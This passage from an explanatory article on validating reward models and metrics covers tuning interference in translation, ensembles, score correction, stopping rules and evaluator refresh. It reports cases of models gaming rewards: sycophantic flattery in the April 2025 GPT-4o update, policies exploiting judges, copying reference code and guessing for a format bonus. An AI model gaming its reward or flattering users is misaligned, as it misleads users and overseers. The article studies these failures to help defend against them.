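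But removing the tuned systems also changed which systems were being compared, which could raise or lower an evaluator's agreement for reasons unrelated to tuning. The sentinel gained almost twice as much as COMET-22, although it is an unlikely target for tuning. Perhaps the remaining systems were easier to rank by fluency alone, in which case COMET-22 would have benefited too. Or perhaps the sentinel shares errors with COMET-22, since its developers trained the same kind of encoder on similar WMT ratings, and the tuned systems exploited those errors as well. Command R 7B's agreement fell by 0.090, which no theory about metric tuning predicts.

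CometKiwi also doesn't fit the simplest explanation well, because teams often use it to choose translations, yet its agreement rose by only 0.025. A more convincing test would remove many random groups of systems of similar quality and see how often COMET-22's agreement rises by as much as 0.060. An even better test would check directly whether COMET-22 scores the tuned systems higher than untuned systems that people rate equally. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training, which is sensible even if tuning explains only part of the change.

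### Ensembles of evaluators

An ensemble combines several evaluators, so that an output has to score well on all or most of them. Of the methods that Kovacs and colleagues had people rate, the best one ranks the 128 candidates by each metric and picks the candidate with the best average rank. Human raters found its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding, and it was the best method in five of the six language pairs. It used word-overlap scores as well as neural metrics. Word-overlap scores are poor measures of quality on their own, but their errors differ from those of neural metrics, which may be why they were useful here.

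In the earlier model of shared and private errors, averaging $k$ evaluators divides the variance of the private errors by $k$ but leaves the shared error unchanged. With the same variances as before, real quality makes up 50% of the rise in score for one evaluator, 63% for five and at most 67% for any number. Adding more evaluators of the same kind therefore soon helps very little, but replacing one with an evaluator that lacks the shared error still helps.

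Research on reward models agrees with this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, published in 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues optimized against groups of reward models that differed only in their random starting points, and measured quality with a separate gold reward model. They compared a simple average with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score in the group, and the other subtracts a multiple of the group's variance from its average:

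$$r_{\min}(x,y) = \min_i r_i(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{var}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose five reward models score two replies to the question about insulin. The first reply gets 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, and the second gets 6.5 from every model. The first has the higher average, 7 to 6.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 6.5 to 3. The cautious rules lower a reply's score when the models disagree, because disagreement is a sign that at least one of them may be wrong. Coste and colleagues found that these rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, and also in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty.

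These rules can't detect an error that every ensemble member makes, because the members then don't disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, published the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found this problem. Ensembles worked better when the reward models came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in the final stage of training, but some reward hacking persisted with every ensemble. For example, policies trained for helpfulness learned to format answers as lists, which all the reward models overrated. The gold model in Coste's experiment may also have shared such preferences.

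An ensemble also leaves fewer evaluators for an independent check. If a team puts every metric it has into the reward, all of them become interfering metrics and none is left. It may be better to keep the most accurate evaluator from an unrelated family out of training, even if including it would improve the policy a little.

### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose MINTADJUST, a correction that estimates what a metric's score would have been without interference. They train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores. The training data contains only translations that were not chosen with COMET. Suppose translations with a certain combination of the other four scores usually get a COMET score of 85. If a translation chosen with COMET has that combination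 and gets 89, MINTADJUST replaces the 89 with about 85.

They tested the method on WMT24's human ratings by comparing the COMET-tuned Tower system with the other systems. The second column uses only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Evaluator | All systems (SPA) | High-quality systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
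| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

The correction gained a negligible 0.0001 over all systems. It gained 0.007 among high-quality systems, but on only 32 comparisons. One variant, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations, reached 0.866. That is more promising, but Pombal and colleagues compared 18 variants on the same human ratings and this one scored best, so it would probably do less well on new data.

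The gain is limited because the correction relies on other metrics, and choosing translations with COMET also inflates the scores of metrics related to it. If all the inputs rise together, the random forest cannot distinguish the inflation from a real improvement.

The uncorrected scores are more informative than the correction. COMET evaluated the system that had used it about as accurately as MetricX and XCOMET did, so a team that switched to either of those neural metrics would have gained nothing. chrF was far less accurate than all three even though it has little in common with COMET, which shows that a second evaluator has to be accurate as well as independent.

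### When the test resembles the training cases

Interference can also come from the test itself. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models and measured their misbehaviour on a set of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on the test but not their results in separate audits. Other kinds of training helped even though they looked much less like the test. For example, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

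In this case the scores could all have been correct. A model can improve in the situations it trained on without improving elsewhere, and a second evaluator scoring the same outputs would confirm the good result. The separate audits were useful because they changed both the situations and the scorer. The equivalent in translation would be to test a metric-tuned model on new subjects and kinds of text as well as with a different metric. Improvement on a test is also better evidence when the training didn't resemble the test, as with the advice on dilemmas.

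### Fresh human ratings

Kovacs and colleagues recommend human evaluation, where a team can afford it, for any system that uses a metric to choose its outputs. The raters need to judge the optimized model's own outputs and, as a baseline, the model's outputs for the same inputs before optimization. If the same people rate both sets without knowing which is which, the team can measure the change directly.

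Prediction-powered evaluation can use metric scores to get more precise estimates from a small number of human ratings, but the scores may add little here. On the translations in Kovacs and colleagues' study, MetricX had a Kendall correlation with the human scores of only 0.25 from Chinese to English and 0.07 from English to German. Most of those translations had already been selected using some metric, which leaves smaller differences for the metrics to detect. There is no matching figure for unselected translations, so it isn't clear how much of the weak correlation is due to selection.

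Automatic scores can also distort a human evaluation when they are used to choose which systems people rate. WMT can't afford to have people rate every system, so it uses the automatic ranking to choose about 18 per language pair. The rest keep their automatic rank as the official result. A metric-tuned system can therefore displace a better one, and no human rating will reveal the mistake. In 2025, several systems that wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script also reached the human evaluation because the automatic ranking had not flagged them.

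A team faces the same risk when it uses the training evaluator to decide which checkpoint people should rate. The ratings may show that the final policy is worse than the starting one but can't show that an earlier checkpoint was better than both. The team can avoid this by including a few checkpoints regardless of their scores, though this requires more ratings.

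## Validation before, during and after a training run

Validating an evaluator before training means testing it on outputs from the starting policy or from other models. Training changes the policy, so the test result gradually stops applying. A project at Meta shows how quickly this can happen. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. As the developers collected new comparisons of answers, they retrained their reward model on all the data so far. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each reward model got right, where guessing would score 50%.

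| Reward model's latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model lost 15 points in less than a month. On comparisons from live conversations, it fell from 60.8% to about 50%. Some of the loss may come from changes in what users talked about, since the policy that wrote the answers wasn't the only difference between the batches.

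Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so training fits it best to the answers most common in its training data. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers therefore generally won't produce the best reward model for a later policy's answers.

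### Before training starts

A team first has to decide what the evaluator will score and which errors are unacceptable. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with separate instructions for annotators. It also left out every comparison in which an annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one. Separating the two required a second annotation effort and a second model, but the tasks did differ. The safety model got 64.5% of safety comparisons right and only 56.2% of helpfulness comparisons.

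The next step is to test the evaluator on samples from the policy that the team will train. Meta's annotators compared answers from variants of the current Llama 2 model, and the developers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The helpfulness model chose the answer annotators preferred 80.7% of the time when they called it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they saw almost no difference. A team should report accuracy separately for these groups, because a policy's samples for one prompt are often close in quality.

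The test labels also need to be reliable. When Nie and colleagues used one label per comparison, they measured a reward model's accuracy as 59.0% both before and after training. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Collecting three labels costs three times as much, and the unanimous cases are probably easier than average, so they are better for comparing two reward models than for estimating either one's accuracy.

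The next step is a small optimization trial, which needs extra samples and an answer key but no training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, had its judge choose among N answers to questions with known solutions. It then compared the accuracy of the judge's choices with the share of questions for which at least one of the N was right.

Chang and colleagues ran trial training on several sets of prompts. With one varied set, the reward rose slowly while the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The reward model also couldn't reliably assess complex instructions or tasks involving tools, so they limited its use to 75,815 prompts from a dataset of short conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

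Using a smaller policy can reduce the compute needed for each training trial. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model that preceded training of a 660-billion-parameter one. The two main runs at full size took about 198 and 80 hours on 512 GPUs, or roughly 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours. But a small policy may miss exploits that a large one would find, and short trials can miss failures that appear late in training.

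### Setting the stopping rules

It is best to write the stopping rules before training, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. Meta's rule came from the failure of the twelfth version of its social chat model. The reward model preferred that version's answers to the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Meta released the new version to a random group of users anyway, and engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%.

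Nie and colleagues now keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, ideally at about 60%. This limit takes almost no effort to check, and the next three versions had positive engagement trends. But it is based mainly on one failure, and a model that really was much better would also exceed it. The disagreement between the two sets of prompts seems a more useful warning than the limit.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having an LLM judge compare the trained model with its starting point on at least 500 prompts. It treats a rising reward with a flat win rate as a sign of reward hacking, and a drop of more than 2% on a capability benchmark as a reason to investigate. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the guide's target of a 55% win rate is barely distinguishable from no improvement. The guide reserves human evaluation for choosing the final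 model because it is too slow and expensive to use during training, but this means there is no human evidence during the run, when stopping would help most.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A team can confirm any alarm on a second sample before abandoning a run.

Some useful checks need no raters. Nie and colleagues count emojis, stock phrases and response length throughout training. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 steps. They attribute this rise, which no test of the reward model alone would have found, to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

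When tasks have known answers, a team can also track the judge's accuracy during the run. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, plots the judge's agreement with the truth and the policy's accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, the judge chose between two solutions, and only the chosen one earned a reward. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. Changing how a judge gives its verdict can therefore require more frequent checks.

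### A checkpoint with uncertain results

In this invented example, a team pauses a chatbot's training at steps 200 and 400. At each pause, people compare the chatbot's answers with the starting policy's on 200 new, randomly chosen prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

| | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lead over the starting policy | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Win rate that this lead implies | 60% | 71% |
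| Human win rate | 58% | 52% |
| 95% confidence interval | 51–65% | 45–59% |

The third row would look alarming on a chart, but the fall of 6 points has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times0.42}{200}+\frac{0.52\times0.48}{200}} \approx 0.050$$

The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 4. The team can't conclude that quality fell between the two checkpoints or that the model at step 400 is better than the starting policy.

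The results show that the reward model has become unreliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward lead implies that people would prefer the new answers about 71% of the time, far above the observed interval of 45–59%. At step 200, the implied and observed win rates agreed well. The sensible decision is to pause the run, keep the step-200 checkpoint and investigate the reward model.

If the team wants to know whether quality fell, people should compare the two checkpoints directly. Win rates of 58% and 52% against the starting policy imply that the step-400 model would win about 44% of comparisons with the step-200 model. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 540 direct comparisons, or about 2,150 in total if each checkpoint is still compared with the starting policy. At five minutes per comparison, the direct test takes about 45 hours of work.

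People should also read a separate sample of the highest-scoring answers. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of all answers but in 20% of the highest-scoring ones. A random sample of 200 answers has a 13% chance of missing it, while a sample of 20 high-scoring answers has a 1% chance. The high-scoring sample can't be used to estimate the win rate, because it is not typical of what users will see.

### Refreshing or replacing the evaluator

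The most direct way to fix an outdated reward model is to train it on new human labels. In Meta's social chat project, this raised accuracy on the December batch from 61.9% to 74.2% without reducing it much on any earlier batch. The *Llama 2* developers collected new comparisons every week and gathered labels on the latest model's answers before each round of tuning. They warn that accuracy can otherwise degrade quickly. By the end, they had collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, which few teams could afford.

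Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper method that reuses the old labels. It gives each old comparison a weight based on how much more probable its two answers have become:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

If training has doubled the probability of one answer in a comparison and tripled the probability of the other, the team gives that comparison six times as much weight when it retrains the reward model. In experiments on summaries and chatbot answers, policies trained this way did better than those trained with standard PPO or DPO.

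Reweighting can't supply evidence that is missing from the old data. At a KL divergence of 5 nats, a typical answer from the new policy is about $e^5$, or 148, times as probable as it was under the starting policy, and a typical pair of answers is about 22,000 times as probable. A set of 22,000 old comparisons would therefore contain roughly one such pair. Reweighting suits modest changes in the policy, but after larger changes people have to label new answers.

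The *MiniMax-M1* developers adjust their judge only when they see a problem. They had tried to keep it from favoring long answers by varying the training data, adding adversarial examples and changing the model's design, but these measures often failed once reinforcement learning began. They now monitor whether answers are getting longer without getting better, and recalibrate the judge as soon as that happens.

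A team that corrects a reward model for length bias has to measure the remaining bias among answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers that best-of-n sampling and GRPO compare. Measuring across a whole dataset can hide the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines a method that subtracts the effect of length from reward scores. Across all answers in one dataset, the method cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became stronger than before for three of four leading reward models, which now favoured short answers. On maths problems, all four favoured long answers more strongly than before.

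Other methods update the reward model almost continuously. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between small updates to the reward model and the policy, and finds that earlier online methods improve for some time and then collapse. These experiments used a simulator instead of human annotators to make the choices, so they don't show whether people could keep up.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model without new labels. The reward model scores the policy's current answers, discards the ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest as good and bad examples. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, which differed between eight over-optimized answers and eight normal ones. In its case study, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. Both methods adapt the reward model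 to the policy's current answers. But a reward model that confidently overrates apologies could learn to overrate them even more if it trains on its own scores.

Some evaluators are unsuitable even when their data is recent. Nie and colleagues at Meta trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, but decided not to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom for a useful clarifying question. Meta used the models only to help select answers for fine-tuning, a milder form of optimization. OpenAI had used similar feedback as a reward a year before Meta published this account.

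### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data.

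Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the cause.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

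The A/B test and the new reward both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test had the same weakness as a metric used for both tuning and evaluation. Among the sources of evidence in the account that did not rely on these ratings, only the expert testers pointed to a problem.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a few days of exposure affected many people.

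OpenAI then decided that problems with personality, deception or reliability could block a release even if the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early test phase for some updates. These changes will delay some good updates, because testers' impressions can be wrong too. The delays seem acceptable when the alternative is to find a fault after release, in a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

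A reward can have side effects well beyond its intended use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions.

The habit also spread to answers without that personality, probably helped by training on the model's own outputs. Users and employees noticed it before the company knew the cause, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found out. The audit compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without the creature words. During training, a team could run the same comparison on the words whose frequency is growing fastest, using scores and outputs it already has.

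### What developers disclose about their evaluators

Chang and colleagues complain that published accounts of post-training often resemble a system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing, more than a recipe another team could follow. Accounts of how developers validate their reward models and judges are uneven.

| Account | Information given | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
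| Nie and colleagues | Accuracy on later batches, a failed version and user tests | Number of comparisons behind the accuracy figures |
| *MiniMax-M1* | Human-labelled test, best-of-n trial and monitoring of length | The judge's accuracy and the threshold for recalibration |
| Chang and colleagues | Name of the reward model, failed trials and training curves | Accuracy on their own policy's answers |
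| OpenAI on GPT-4o | Which signals changed and which tests passed | Weights of the rewards and test scores |

Only Nie and colleagues report their reward model's accuracy on answers from later policies, which is the most direct evidence of whether a validation still applies. Chang and colleagues tracked rewards on a separate set of prompts during the final stage, but they computed those rewards with the same reward model they used for training. This check can reveal overfitting to the training prompts but not exploitation of the reward model. They also report results from Arena-Hard, which uses a different judge.

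Developers sometimes publish failures. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the model learned to exploit a helpfulness reward model and got worse at complex reasoning. Such reports are useful warnings, but outsiders can't tell whether one company's evaluators are more reliable than another's without comparable accuracy figures.

### Testing first, updating throughout or checking by program

Developers disagree about which stage of validation should get most of their effort. The case for strict testing before training is strongest when faults are hard to undo. For example, the goblin habit got into data used to train later models, and the sycophantic update reached users before anyone understood it. Testing first can also save a team from paying for a long run with a bad evaluator. However, no advance test covers outputs that the policy has not yet learned to produce, and the MiniMax developers found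 that their advance tests often failed to prevent length bias.

Continual updating deals with this directly, and Meta's accuracy figures are good evidence that it works. But it is expensive and depends on the quality of the new labels. If raters approve convincing wrong answers, each update will teach the reward model the same mistake. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or falls. A team that updates its evaluator still needs a fixed outside test, both to detect this and because scores from different versions of a reward model are not comparable.

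Other developers avoid learned rewards where they can. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules and test programs wherever possible, because they resist manipulation. A program can check millions of maths answers consistently, without being influenced by their style, and much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and coding has come from such rewards.

Checkable rewards can still be exploited. In *Kevin* (2025), a model earned rewards for writing fast code for graphics processors. Smaller models often copied the reference solution instead of writing their own, and a stronger one rewrote only the easy parts. The developers had to give zero reward to any answer that used the reference library's functions. Chang and colleagues removed a bonus for giving an answer in the right format because their search model had learned to earn it by guessing without searching.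 A programmer can usually read a rule like these, see the loophole and close it, but this is much harder when a neural network assigns the reward.

The more serious limitation is that programs can check only a small part of what people want from a model. Honesty, for example, is hard to score. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 20% chance of being right does better on average by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. Subtracting 1 for a wrong answer fixes this, since guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. But this works only for questions with an answer key. A program can check that a reply to the woman's question about insulin mentions low blood sugar, but not whether its reassurance is misleading.

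Harmlessness is just as difficult, because the same information can be safe in one conversation and dangerous in another. A simple rule against certain words would give a perfect score to a model that refused every request. Chang and colleagues used a learned reward in their final stage partly because none of the earlier stages, most of which used checkable rewards, examined final answers for harmful content.

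Many developers therefore combine rule-based and learned rewards. The *MiniMax-M1* team started with rule-based rewards and gradually added tasks scored by a judge. According to besthub.dev's *How DeepSeek‑R1’s Reinforcement Learning Earned a Nature Cover*, DeepSeek used model-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, to avoid reward hacking. Putting the learned reward last, as Amazon also did, leaves less time for exploitation but doesn't make the evaluator more accurate about honesty or harm. Even a short final stage needs advance tests and fresh human ratings.
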